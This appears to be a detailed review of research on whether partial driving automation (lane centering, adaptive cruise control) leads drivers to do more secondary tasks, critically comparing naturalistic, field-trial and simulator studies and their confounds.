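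The table does not establish that borrowers were more distracted than owners, because the borrowers' clips were 15 seconds long and the owners' were 10, and a longer clip is more likely to include a task. When Russell and colleagues shortened their window to 6 seconds, the overall share of clips with a task fell from 62% to 53%. Comparisons within each group do not have this problem.

### The commuters

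Of the 30 drivers in the study by Cooper and colleagues, nine drove a 2018 Volvo XC90, eight a 2017 Tesla Model S, six a 2018 Tesla Model 3, six a 2019 Nissan Rogue and one a 2018 Cadillac CT6. The researchers coded 297 hours of interstate commuting. To keep their expectations from affecting the coding, they put tape over the part of the monitor that showed the automation's status and removed it only after coding the driver's behavior.

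Drivers in the study drove manually on the one day a week without automation, and during parts of other days when they chose to switch it off. The results depend on which of these two kinds of manual driving is compared with automated driving.

| Task | Automation on, compared with manual driving by choice | Automation on, compared with days when drivers had to leave it off |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks added together | More | No significant difference |
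| Listening to the radio | More | More |
| Texting | More | No significant difference |
| Phone calls, navigation, video | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When automated driving is compared with the manual days, the only clear increase is in listening to the radio, one of the least worrying things a driver can do. From the ordinary days alone, a researcher would have concluded that automation increases texting. However, the study had only 30 drivers, so it could have missed a moderate increase in texting.

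### Do drivers simply use automation on easier roads?

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and their choices depend on driving conditions. Among the borrowers, Russell and colleagues found that the odds of using it were about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as in business and industrial areas, and about half as high in rain as in clear weather. Drivers also used it less when traffic restricted their movement. If drivers also save their phones for easy conditions, phone use could be more common with automation on even if automation doesn't cause it.

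Trip length can have the same effect. On the borrowers' longest trips, which averaged about 160 minutes, they had at least one automated function on in 85% of clips and were doing a secondary task in 78%. On trips averaging 33 minutes, the figures were 71% and 61%. Most of the extra tasks on long trips were conversations with a passenger, and people presumably take passengers on long trips for reasons unrelated to lane centering.

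For the owners, Dunn and colleagues matched driving by time and speed, but not by traffic or type of road. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, an analysis of 47 vehicles, found no sizeable difference in time of day between driving with Level 2 and driving in general, while most Level 2 use took place on motorways. This suggests that time of day matters less than type of road. Matching on speed helps to separate motorways from side streets, but driving at 60 mph in light traffic would still match driving at 60 mph in heavy truck traffic.

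The commuters' results are what one would expect if traffic explained most of the difference. As a made-up example, suppose a driver texts 6% of the time in light traffic and 2% in heavy traffic, whether or not automation is on. Three quarters of the commute is in light traffic, and on ordinary days the driver uses automation only then.

| Kind of driving | Traffic | Time spent texting |
|---|---|---|
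| Automation on | All light | 6% |
| Manual by choice | All heavy | 2% |
| Manual on instruction | 75% light, 25% heavy | 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5% |

Automation has no effect on this driver, yet texting looks three times as common with automation on as when the driver chooses to drive manually. On the day the driver is told to drive manually, the texting rate is between the two. Cooper and colleagues found the same order in their averages for texting, radio listening and all tasks combined, and they also suggest that driving demand explains it.

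The example also shows a remaining flaw in their comparison. A day of manual driving includes the heavy traffic in which drivers would have switched the automation off, so the automated stretches are still easier on average. That should make automation look worse than it is. Comparing whole days when automation was allowed with whole days when it was not would remove this bias but also dilute any real effect, because drivers did not use the automation all the time.

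Another way to control for differences between roads is to have everyone drive the same route. In a separate part of their project, Russell and colleagues had 48 people each drive a Tesla alone for 125 miles on a set highway route in Virginia, charge it, and drive back. Half drove by day and half by night. Drivers were doing a secondary task in 64.7% of clips with both steering and speed control on and in 72.7% of clips with neither on, a difference that again just missed statistical significance.

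The drivers' secondary tasks on that route also differed with automation. They were eating in 8.4% of the automated clips and none of the manual ones, but browsing on a phone in 1.6% of the automated clips and 6.1% of the manual ones. The comparison is uncertain because only 66 clips were manual, and 6.1% of them is four clips. The drivers also covered more than 9,000 miles with both functions on and fewer than 600 with neither. They may have had a reason for switching both off, which could also have affected what else they did while driving.

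Easier roads therefore explain much of the raw difference among the commuters and probably some of it among the owners. They do not explain why borrowers in the same region showed no increase, since the borrowers also favored interstates and good weather.

### Why would owners differ from borrowers?

Owners were recorded for a year, and most had already had their cars for months, while borrowers had theirs for four weeks. When Dunn and colleagues left out the five owners who had had their cars for less than three months when they joined, the odds ratio for tasks that need the eyes or hands rose from 1.81 to about 2. This fits the idea that people do more secondary tasks as they get used to the automation, but dropping five drivers out of 30 can shift an odds ratio by that much for other reasons.

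Owners also chose to buy the technology, and someone who pays extra for Autopilot may already have wanted to do other things in the car. A general fondness for texting cannot explain the gap between automation on and off, because the researchers compared each owner with himself or herself. It could explain why owners show a gap and borrowers do not, if people who want to text at the wheel tend to buy cars that make it easier.

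The drivers who borrowed cars were also unusual. They had to drive at least 60 miles each weekday, own a smartphone with Bluetooth, and have no recent license suspension. Researchers gave them about an hour and a half of orientation, including a test drive, and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and not to trust the system in heavy rain, fog or sharp bends. Owners might have had only a few minutes of instruction from a dealer. People may also be more careful with a university's car than with their own.

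The two groups differ in experience, self-selection, training and cars, so comparing them cannot show which of these factors matters. Following the same people over time can at least isolate the effect of experience.

Another possible explanation for the owners' data is that drivers may switch the automation on because they want to answer a message. In that case, the total amount of texting might be the same in a car without automation. Dunn and colleagues accept this possibility. Their clips are 10 seconds long and taken from the middle of ordinary driving, so they cannot show whether the automation or the phone use came first.

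### Do the cameras and instructions change behavior?

All these drivers knew that researchers were filming them. Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers appeared to get used to the equipment in less than an hour. But Cooper and colleagues found that the commuters texted exceptionally little in the first week and much more afterward, which suggests that it can take longer. The commuters may have been wary of the cameras or busy learning an unfamiliar car.

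The cameras also ran during manual driving, so they do not necessarily bias the comparison. But if being filmed makes drivers text less overall, there is less texting for automation to change, and a real effect is harder to detect. It would be a bigger problem if drivers thought the researchers were mainly interested in their behavior with automation on, because they might then put the phone away at those times.

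Instructions also differ between the studies. Researchers encouraged the commuters to use the automation, and the commuters had it on more than 70% of the time, with individuals ranging from 25% to 99%. The borrowers were paid for mileage but not for using the automation, and the owners had no instructions about it.

Encouraging people to use automation probably makes a difference in secondary tasks harder to find. Drivers who switch it on because a researcher suggested it are not doing so to free a hand for the phone, and they may use it in busier traffic than owners would. The commuter study is therefore better at isolating automation's effect on drivers. The owners' data are closer to how people use automation unprompted, including any habit of turning it on to text.

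### What changes over hours and weeks?

Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers go through three phases. In the first, the novelty phase, they test the system and do not fully trust it. In the second, they settle into using it and may begin to rely on it too much. In the third, as experienced users, they may become inattentive or drowsy because so little happens. The researchers inferred this sequence by comparing new borrowers with established owners, and did not follow anyone from one phase to the next.

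Klauer, Han and colleagues went back to the borrowers' recordings in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)* to look for such a change within the four weeks. They counted hours of Level 2 use instead of days since the driver got the car, and divided them into under 3, 3 to 8, and over 8 hours. The analysis included the 82 of the 120 borrowers who had used Level 2 for more than 3 hours. It covered secondary tasks that an earlier study of ordinary cars had linked to a higher risk of crashing, such as texting, which the researchers called high-risk.

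High-risk tasks became more common from phase to phase when Level 2 was on and less common when it was available but off. These trends differed significantly (interaction p = 0.005). In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, a set of slides on the same work, Klauer and Fincannon add that neither automation nor phase had a significant effect on its own among the borrowers. Among 33 owners, high-risk tasks were more common with Level 2 on than off.

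This helps to reconcile the earlier results. An upward trend and a downward trend can cancel out in a four-week average, which may be why Russell and colleagues found no change over time in the same group of borrowers. They tested for change by week instead of by hours of use, and one driver may use Level 2 for eight hours in the first week while another takes the whole month to reach eight hours. They also counted every kind of task, so a shift toward phones could be hard to detect among thousands of remarks to passengers.

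The opposite trends could also mean that drivers shifted their phone use to stretches with the automation on, without using their phones more overall. For example, a driver might learn to save messages for those stretches and still send the same number in total. Whether that shift is safer or more dangerous depends on the risk of glancing at a phone with the automation on and with it off. Klauer and Fincannon stress that the "high-risk" label comes from cars without automation and may not apply to cars with it.

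The mix of drivers also changes between phases, because the last phase includes only those who used Level 2 for at least 8 hours. If these heavy users also use their phones more with the automation on, part of the increase comes from that change in the mix.

Cooper and colleagues found that the commuters' use of phones and visual-manual tasks grew over the six to eight weeks whether or not the automation was on. For all tasks combined, their results table gives p = 0.031 for the interaction between week and condition, which would mean that the trends with and without automation differed. But the accompanying test statistic of 1.18 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.31, so the table probably has a misplaced decimal point, and the researchers themselves treat the trends as the same.

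Much of the growth in texting came between the first and second weeks, and texting was roughly stable after that. The number of participants fell from 30 in the second and third weeks to 17 in the seventh and 12 in the eighth.

Familiarity with the car or the cameras could explain such a general increase without any role for automation. Two other results are harder to explain that way. The system's warnings to hold the wheel or look at the road became more frequent over the weeks, although drivers used the automation no more than before. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), which covers the wider project, also reports on drives that participants made with a researcher on board before and after the weeks of commuting. At first they paid more attention to the road with the automation on than in manual driving. After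 the commuting period, their attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler of two highway sections, though brain recordings did not show this change.

Participants also told Strayer and colleagues that they did more unrelated activities with the automation on and grew more comfortable letting their minds wander. The first statement seems to contradict the video, but people naturally compare automated driving with the manual driving they remember, including driving in heavy traffic, when they put the phone away. Mind-wandering would not have shown up on video.

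There is thus fairly good evidence that drivers supervise the automation less closely as they gain experience with it. It is less clear that the automation itself causes them to do more visual-manual tasks. Data from the borrowers' hours of use support that claim, but data from the commuters' weeks of use do not. Neither study lasted long enough to show what new drivers do once their habits settle.

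### Newer results and newer systems

The most recent analysis suggests that drivers do more secondary tasks when automation is on. Klauer and colleagues (2026) combined four naturalistic datasets: one of drivers new to Level 2, two of experienced users, and one of drivers whose cars had no automation. Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a larger share of the time, with Level 2 on than with it available but off. Drivers new to Level 2 spent longer than experienced users on tasks involving the central screen and instrument panel, so inexperience can lengthen distractions even when it does not make them more likely.

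This analysis improves on the earlier ones by using four datasets instead of two and by separating the frequency of secondary tasks from the time spent on them, which addresses a weakness of the earlier clip counts. However, it still uses moments when drivers had chosen to leave the automation off, and that kind of comparison was misleading in the commuter study. Given the research team, some of the drivers are probably also the same as in the earlier papers.

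Nearly all the cars whose model years are given above date from 2014 to 2019, and nearly all required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The only hands-free system was Super Cruise in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, and only one driver used it. None of the percentages comes from Tesla's FSD (Supervised). We therefore cannot tell from the older studies whether hands-free driving or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes has the stronger effect on phone use.

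The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech to update this evidence. The project uses up to 18 months of recordings from each of more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars. The researchers plan to examine whether drivers switch the automation on when they are about to do something distracting, which 10-second clips could not show.

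FSD (Supervised) makes it harder to compare automated with manual driving. If an owner uses it on 95% of trips, the remaining manual driving will be unrepresentative, made up mostly of car parks, bad weather and moments when the system could not continue. Researchers would learn little about how that person would drive an ordinary car by matching automated clips to these manual ones. They would do better to ask some owners to drive manually on randomly chosen days, as the commuters did, and to compare whole days.

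## Does automated steering distract drivers more than automated speed control?

In simulators, drivers take on far more secondary tasks when the car steers for them than when it only controls its speed. Evidence from real roads suggests the same, but it comes from few drivers and few hours. The difference matters because carmakers have sold adaptive cruise control (ACC) since 1995. If ACC alone distracted drivers as much as Level 2 automation does, the problem would be decades old and lane centering would have added little to it.

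### Why steering keeps the eyes on the road

Small errors in steering become dangerous much sooner than small errors in speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 70 mph in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide. If it points half a degree away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at about 27 centimetres a second and reaches the line in 3.3 seconds. If the same car is two seconds behind another one and going 2 mph faster, it takes 70 seconds to close the gap.

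People who steer by hand have to look at the road and correct their course at least every 3 seconds, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014). In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) add that drivers on an open motorway can control their speed mostly by reacting, for example by easing off when the gap to the car ahead shrinks, but to steer they have to see a bend before the car gets there.

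Drivers have much less time to adjust their speed when the car ahead brakes hard, but hard braking is rare, whereas drivers must steer constantly. One would therefore expect automated steering to let drivers look away from the road, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) only to spare them from working the pedals.

### How much attention does each function free?

In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) tested automated steering and automated speed control separately and together. Thirty people sat in the front half of a Ford Orion facing a computer monitor and followed a car at 70 mph along a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. They drove for ten minutes in each of four conditions, in random order. Whenever they had time to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated stick figures matched. The researchers counted correct answers as a measure of spare attention and asked participants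 to rate their workload.

| Condition | Correct answers | Self-rated workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 106 | 63.3 |
| ACC only | 114 | 61.4 |
| Automated steering only | 179 | 35.4 |
| Both | 215 | 19.6 |

Participants gave 73 more correct answers with automated steering alone and 8 more with ACC alone, an increase that could be due to chance. But when the car was already steering itself, adding ACC led to 36 more, perhaps because drivers can't make much use of the attention ACC frees while they still have to watch the lane. Some participants also said ACC seemed to force them through corners faster than they wanted, so it may have added work as well as removing it.

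An earlier experiment in the same simulator had found that ACC freed a substantial amount of attention. Young and Stanton (2004) discuss this conflicting result in *Taking the load off*. Participants in the earlier experiment drove only on a straight road, where steering takes little effort. They also all drove manually before trying ACC, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

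These experiments measure how much drivers can do when a researcher gives them a task, not how much they would choose to do. They may also exaggerate the benefit of automated steering because, as Carsten and colleagues point out, staying in a lane is harder in a simulator that doesn't move.

### What do drivers choose to do with the time?

Carsten and colleagues tested 49 people in the University of Leeds simulator, a full Jaguar cab on a moving platform. Participants were free to watch DVDs, read magazines, do puzzles, eat snacks, groom themselves or listen to the radio as they drove. Everyone drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. The first drive was manual. On the second, 25 people had ACC and 24 had automated steering. On the third, everyone had both.

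| Share of the drive with a DVD running | Manual | One function automated | Both automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC group | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Automated steering group | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Adaptive cruise control made almost no difference to DVD use, while automated steering raised it more than tenfold. However, the difference between the groups on the second drive was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). About half of the participants never turned the DVD on, so the averages depend on how many keen viewers were in each group.

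The two groups differed less in the eye-tracking results. Drivers in both groups spent significantly less time looking at the center of the road once one function was automated, a drop of 0.65 standard deviations with ACC and 0.50 with automated steering. ACC drivers evidently did look around more, even though they seldom watched a film.

The traffic also made speed control unusually easy. People with automated steering met a slower car ahead only if they broke the speed limit, so they had little to do except hold 70 mph. In dense traffic they would have had to watch their distance from the car ahead, and might have been less tempted to watch the DVD. The researchers had also told all participants that the automation was 100% reliable, although they asked participants to take the same care as on a real road.

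On the third drive, both groups had the same automation, but the people who had started with automated steering still watched DVDs almost twice as much. Carsten and colleagues think they carried over a habit from the second drive. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, so they may just have liked DVDs more. Because the order of the conditions was never varied, boredom with a road they had already driven twice may also explain some of the increase.

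### The pooled figures

The review by de Winter and colleagues combines 12 studies in which drivers worked through tasks on a display at their own pace. On average, drivers completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control (ACC) as in manual driving, and 261% as many when both speed and steering were automated. In a larger set of 32 studies, self-rated workload was 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with ACC and 22.7% with both automated.

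The 261% is an average of nine results that range from about 155% to 533%. The highest comes from a study with only ten participants. Without it, the average would be about 228%, still more than double. Seven of the nine results come from overlapping research teams that used the same figure-matching task. One of the seven probably reports the same data as the 1997 experiment, because its 30 participants have the same average age and the scores are nearly identical.

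All nine results come from simulators. The review also calls any system that steers and controls speed "highly automated driving", whether or not the driver was supposed to supervise it. The figure is therefore better evidence of what automated steering allows drivers to do than of what they do when supervising it.

A few studies have compared the two in real cars. In one test-track experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, 12 people drove with ACC alone and with automated steering added. With both functions on, ten reached into the back of the car, eight ate, and six texted or emailed. Only one or two did any of these things with ACC alone. The drives with both functions were about twice as long, which gave people more time to get hungry or receive a message. But the share of time spent looking away from the road also rose by a third relative to ACC alone, and a longer drive does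 not by itself raise that share.

Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum compared automation levels on public roads in 2016. According to Reagan and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers who had already used ACC took on more secondary tasks when they drove with partial automation. This suggests that familiarity with ACC may make drivers quicker to trust a car that also steers.

### Does ACC distract drivers on its own?

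Studies of adaptive cruise control (ACC) in real cars have produced conflicting results. In a European field trial, coders examined 416 driving events and found secondary tasks about three times as likely with ACC as without it. In an American trial, 66 drivers spent 19% of their time on secondary tasks both with and without ACC. De Winter and colleagues report both results.

In a 2004 test-track experiment, Rudin-Brown and Parker gave 18 drivers a search task on a display. The drivers completed an average of 4.4 tasks with ACC and 3.9 without it. With ACC, they also took longer to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, 2.7 seconds instead of 2.0. Even a small increase in secondary tasks can therefore accompany a noticeable delay, although the drivers may have been slower partly because they expected ACC to brake for them. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of commercial vehicle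 drivers by Grove and others as evidence that secondary activity increases with ACC.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, followed ten people for four weeks. They counted drivers as disengaged when they were using electronics by hand or had both hands off the wheel. The odds of disengagement rose from the first two weeks to the last two, and rose more with adaptive cruise control on than in manual driving. However, the odds of handling a phone and the odds of having both hands off the wheel each rose only in manual driving.

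ACC probably leads some drivers to do more secondary tasks. But if its effect were as large as that of automated steering in the simulators, these studies would probably agree that it has one.

### The Volvo trials

The field trials by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are the best chance to compare ACC with Level 2 in ordinary driving. The 2017 Volvo S90 can run ACC alone or with lane centering, a combination Volvo calls Pilot Assist. The same driver could therefore use either system, or neither, on the same kind of highway.

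*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the first ten drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With ACC, they were no more likely to be disengaged than in manual driving, and sometimes less likely.

IIHS publicized this study in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which now opens with a correction. The researchers had found errors in how they coded the Volvo video and recoded all of it. They also dropped ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with ACC, whose data had not gone through the same checks. The corrected text describes drivers as 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The later report on all 29 drivers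 gives an odds ratio of 9.6 for that change, and 17.4 for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks.

That later report, from September 2024, divides the drivers into groups A, B and C by their cars' software. The hours below include only usable highway video.

| Group | Drivers | Dates | Software | Total hours | ACC alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Nov 2016–June 2017 | Original | 35.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
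| B | 10 | June 2017–March 2018 | After June 2017 update | 28.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| C | 9 | July 2018–May 2019 | After June 2017 and July 2018 updates | 74.3 | 15.8 | 25.9 |

Reagan and colleagues compared each kind of automation with manual driving for all visual-manual tasks combined. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Group | Weeks | Time on tasks: manual / ACC / Pilot Assist | Odds ratio, ACC | Odds ratio, Pilot Assist |
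|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% / 7.6% / 5.7% | 0.73 (0.58–0.92) | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% / 9.8% / 18.8% | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% / 14.7% / 7.4% | 1.00 (0.51–1.95) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% / 16.3% / 24.7% | 2.01 (1.62–2.50) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% / 18.7% / 31.8% | 1.23 (1.11–1.37) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% / 17.9% / 33.7% | 0.92 (0.58–1.47) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

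The researchers did not compare Pilot Assist directly with ACC, but both odds ratios use manual driving as the baseline, so dividing one by the other gives a rough comparison. In weeks 1 and 2, the odds of a visual-manual task with Pilot Assist were about 0.7 times the odds with ACC in groups A and B, and 1.8 times in group C. In weeks 3 and 4, the ratios were about 2.0 in group A, 1.7 in group B and 1.5 in group C. After drivers had had the car for two weeks, adding automated steering was associated with more secondary tasks in every group.

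The IIHS press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies the results by stating that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Groups A and B did fewer visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, though the difference could be due to chance. Even in weeks 3 and 4, group A's increase in the combined measure was not significant, though its odds of handling a phone rose significantly, to 3.35 times those in manual driving.

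### How much driving is behind these numbers?

The data from groups A and B provide very little evidence on this question. Group B's drivers used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes (0.6 hours) in weeks 3 and 4. They spent 24.7% of that time on visual-manual tasks, which is about 9 minutes spread over ten people. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, so two long meals could account for most of the increase.

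According to IIHS, only four of the ten drivers in group A used ACC alone once they were familiar with the systems, and those four used it infrequently. Comparing ACC with Pilot Assist therefore partly means comparing drivers who preferred different systems.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The odds of a visual-manual task with Pilot Assist were higher in weeks 3 and 4 than in weeks 1 and 2, by a factor of 3.3 in group A and 4.4 in group B. Reagan and colleagues attribute this to growing trust. But the usable video contains an average of only 16 to 18 minutes of Pilot Assist per driver over the month. Klauer, Han and colleagues treated the first 3 hours of Level 2 use as a single early phase, and the drivers in groups A and B probably never got beyond it. They may have quickly come to trust the automation, or they may have grown comfortable in a borrowed car. In group A, the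 odds also rose by a factor of 1.4 during manual driving.

Drivers in Group C did 82% of all the Pilot Assist driving, about 2.9 hours each. From the start, they spent roughly a third of that time on visual-manual tasks. Much of this was probably holding a phone, the habit that set the group apart overall.

In weeks 3 and 4, group C's raw percentages (33.7% with Pilot Assist and 18.7% in manual driving) give an odds ratio of about 2.2. The statistical model, which accounts for differences between drivers, gives only 1.34, with a confidence interval that includes 1. This suggests that some of the raw difference exists because people who did more secondary tasks in any mode also used Pilot Assist more.

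### Why the trials cannot isolate an update

The dealer gave the researchers little information about the two updates. After the first, in June 2017, a researcher who knew the cars drove a familiar route of about 60 miles, and Pilot Assist stayed active almost continuously, even in curves and tunnels. The warnings introduced in July 2018 showed two hands on a steering wheel. If the driver did not respond, the picture turned from amber to red and the repeated tones became pulses.

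Group C had different software and training from the other two groups. Its training stressed the systems' benefits and included a demonstration by a researcher. The researchers also asked group C for at least 100 highway miles a week, whereas the first 20 participants commuted five days a week, with at least 30 minutes of highway driving each way.

Massachusetts was also debating a ban on handheld phones, which took effect in 2020. Reagan and colleagues think news coverage may have made drivers in groups B and C more careful, but group C still held phones the most.

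In the journal version of the report, which the NTSB cites, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C turned to other tasks sooner because its drivers spent so much time on highways, where Pilot Assist works well. This is plausible, but the same drivers also had newer software and more enthusiastic training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign otherwise similar drivers to the old or the new software during the same months. This study could not do that because its two cars both received every update.

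### Does smoother steering invite more distraction?

The June 2017 update made the system more reliable by removing many interruptions. If those interruptions had reminded drivers to pay attention, the update should have increased distraction. Comparing Groups A and B is the fairest way to measure its effect, because both groups had the same recruitment criteria and training.

In weeks 3 and 4, the odds ratio for Pilot Assist against manual driving was 1.21 in group A and 3.32 in group B, which had the smoother steering. This could mean that smoother steering leads to more distraction, but a few people's eating habits are at least as good an explanation, because group B's ratio is based on only about half an hour of driving. If smoother steering had made drivers generally less attentive, we would expect them to use their phones more as well as eat more. With Pilot Assist on, however, group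 B used phones and the car's own controls only 1.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% in group A. Group B also did not use the automation more, even though the steering had improved.

Individual drivers can easily differ by more than any plausible effect of an update. In weeks 3 and 4, group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, while group B's drivers essentially never did. The more urgent warnings did not arrive until July 2018, so they cannot explain the difference. In group C, one driver, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87% of the hands-off time with ACC in weeks 3 and 4.

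The trials do not settle whether smoother steering causes more distraction. The simulator results make some effect likely, because combining automated steering with speed control frees drivers' eyes only if they can rely on the steering. Drivers have less reason to start a film if the car loses the lane every few minutes.

### Sharing the steering

One possible remedy is shared or cooperative steering, which stays on when the driver corrects the car's path, as in some versions of BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that it had moved Pilot Assist in this direction to keep drivers involved, with updates that allowed more manual steering before lane centering disengaged.

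Leaving part of the work to the driver has a cost in lane precision. In a simplified model, the system corrects in proportion to how far the car is from the center of the lane:

correction = k × offset

A steady crosswind pushes the car sideways until the steering correction balances it, at an offset of push / k. If a strong system lets the car settle 10 centimeters from the center, a system with half the k lets it settle at 20 centimeters unless the driver steers to make up the difference. An attentive driver sees and feels that drift, which restores some of the feedback that lane centering removes. But if the driver is looking at a phone, the car is closer to the line than it would have been with the stronger system.

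A system that lets drivers steer also does not require them to. Drivers in Group C had the more permissive version of Pilot Assist and still did visual-manual tasks for about a third of the time they used it. Holding the wheel does not guarantee attention either. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time in weeks 3 and 4, but they were eating, grooming or handling objects for 24% of that time.

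Reagan and colleagues therefore suggest combining shared steering with reminders based on monitoring both the eyes and the hands, but their trials did not test that combination. A useful test would record both where drivers look and what their hands do, since shared steering could keep a driver's hand busy without bringing their eyes back to the road.

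## How do drivers decide when to start and stop a secondary task?

Drivers adjust when, where and for how long they do secondary tasks, which researchers call self-regulation. With automation on, they still choose suitable moments, but they pick more demanding tasks and look away from the road for longer. Drivers are also slow to drop a task they have nearly finished.

*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) sorts drivers' choices about secondary tasks by time scale. Strategic choices, such as never texting at night, take minutes or more and often hold for a whole trip. Tactical choices, such as whether to open a message now, take seconds. Operational choices are the adjustments drivers make during the task, such as looking up sooner in traffic.

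### Choosing where to use the system

In manual driving, some people say they never do secondary tasks in heavy traffic, in bad weather or at night, and others pull over first. Drivers of partially automated cars also decide where to switch the automation on. The borrowers around Washington, D.C., for example, favored interstates and used automation less in rain.

Some owners pick roads where they feel they don't need to watch at all. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) report a 2021 survey of about 600 American owners in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. They asked whether people were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, and those who said yes could name several kinds of road where this applied.

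| | Super Cruise (2018–2021 Cadillacs) | Autopilot (2015–2021 Teslas) | ProPILOT Assist 1.0 (2018–2021 Nissans and Infinitis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Of these, on limited-access highways in free-flowing traffic | 95% | 75% | 79% |
| In heavy stop-and-go traffic | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| On low-speed local roads | 22% | 43% | 21% |
| In bad weather | 5% | 11% | 13% |

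The ProPILOT Assist figures below the first row come from only about 24 people. Most of the confident owners chose the roads where these systems work best. But cars also travel fastest on quiet highways, where a rare mistake does the most damage.

### Deciding to begin

Findings from manual driving are mixed on how well drivers time the start of a secondary task. Ebel and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers were less likely to use a phone at high speed or in sharp turns. In another study, drivers knew how demanding the road was, but this had little influence on whether they did the task. In yet another, drivers avoided starting a task just before the driving got harder, but did not hold off when it was already hard.

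Ebel and colleagues analyzed data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, which employees drove between October 2021 and January 2022. The cars logged every touch on the central screen, and a camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes. The researchers grouped touches into sequences, each ending when the driver didn't touch the screen for more than 10 seconds. They kept 10,139 sequences: 8,655 in manual driving, 770 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 714 with ACC and lane centering.

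When both functions were on, the odds that a sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds that it included a list were 1.6 times as high. The odds for ordinary buttons did not differ. Maps and lists require more looking than a button in a familiar place, so drivers seem to save the more demanding tasks for when the car is assisting them. They also seem to save the map for straight roads, since the odds of using it were about a third lower in bends.

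The data show that drivers who are already using the touchscreen do different things on it when automation is on. They cannot establish the paper's conclusion that automation makes drivers more likely to start touchscreen tasks, because every sequence begins with a touch and the dataset leaves out all driving in which nobody touched the screen.

Drivers might start fewer tasks if they knew in advance when they would have to take over. Wandtner tested this in an experiment with 20 participants, which he reported in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (2018) and also published with Nadja Schömig and Gerald Schmidt. The experiment concerned Level 3 automation, so participants did not have to supervise the car.

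Participants drove 72 km of simulated highway that alternated between manual and automated sections. Each automated section ended with a takeover request before a sharp bend. Occasionally a tablet offered a sentence to copy, and the driver had five seconds to accept or decline. Drivers earned 10 cents for copying a short sentence and 30 cents for a long one, but lost the same amount if they started a sentence and did not finish it.

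Participants accepted an average of 9.7 of the 11 sentences offered during automated driving and 3.1 of the 11 offered during manual driving. Half of them had a display showing the distance to the next change of driving mode. For four of the offers, the task would overlap with a takeover. Drivers with the display accepted 29 of their 40 such offers, and drivers without it accepted 36 of 40.

The preview helped, but drivers who could see a takeover coming still usually accepted the task. The payments and the safety of a simulator may have encouraged them. In a Level 2 car, drivers can anticipate an exit or roadworks in the same way, but they get no preview of a sensor error.

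### How long to look away

Drivers in manual control take shorter glances away from the road when driving is more demanding, for example when turning or following another car. Ebel and colleagues saw the same pattern but found that automation weakens it. Across all roads, the average glance at the screen was 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving, and 20% longer with ACC and lane centering together.

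The coefficients of their more detailed model give these typical glance lengths, in seconds:

| Road | Speed | Manual | ACC | ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | up to 50 km/h | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Straight | 50–100 km/h | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Straight | over 100 km/h | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Curved | up to 50 km/h | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| Curved | 50–100 km/h | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
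| Curved | over 100 km/h | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.60 |

ACC significantly lengthens glances at the screen only on straight roads above 50 km/h. In bends, where the driver still has to steer, it makes no significant difference. In a fast bend, drivers with both ACC and lane centering on look at the screen for 47% longer than drivers with ACC alone, and about as long as they would in a slow bend.

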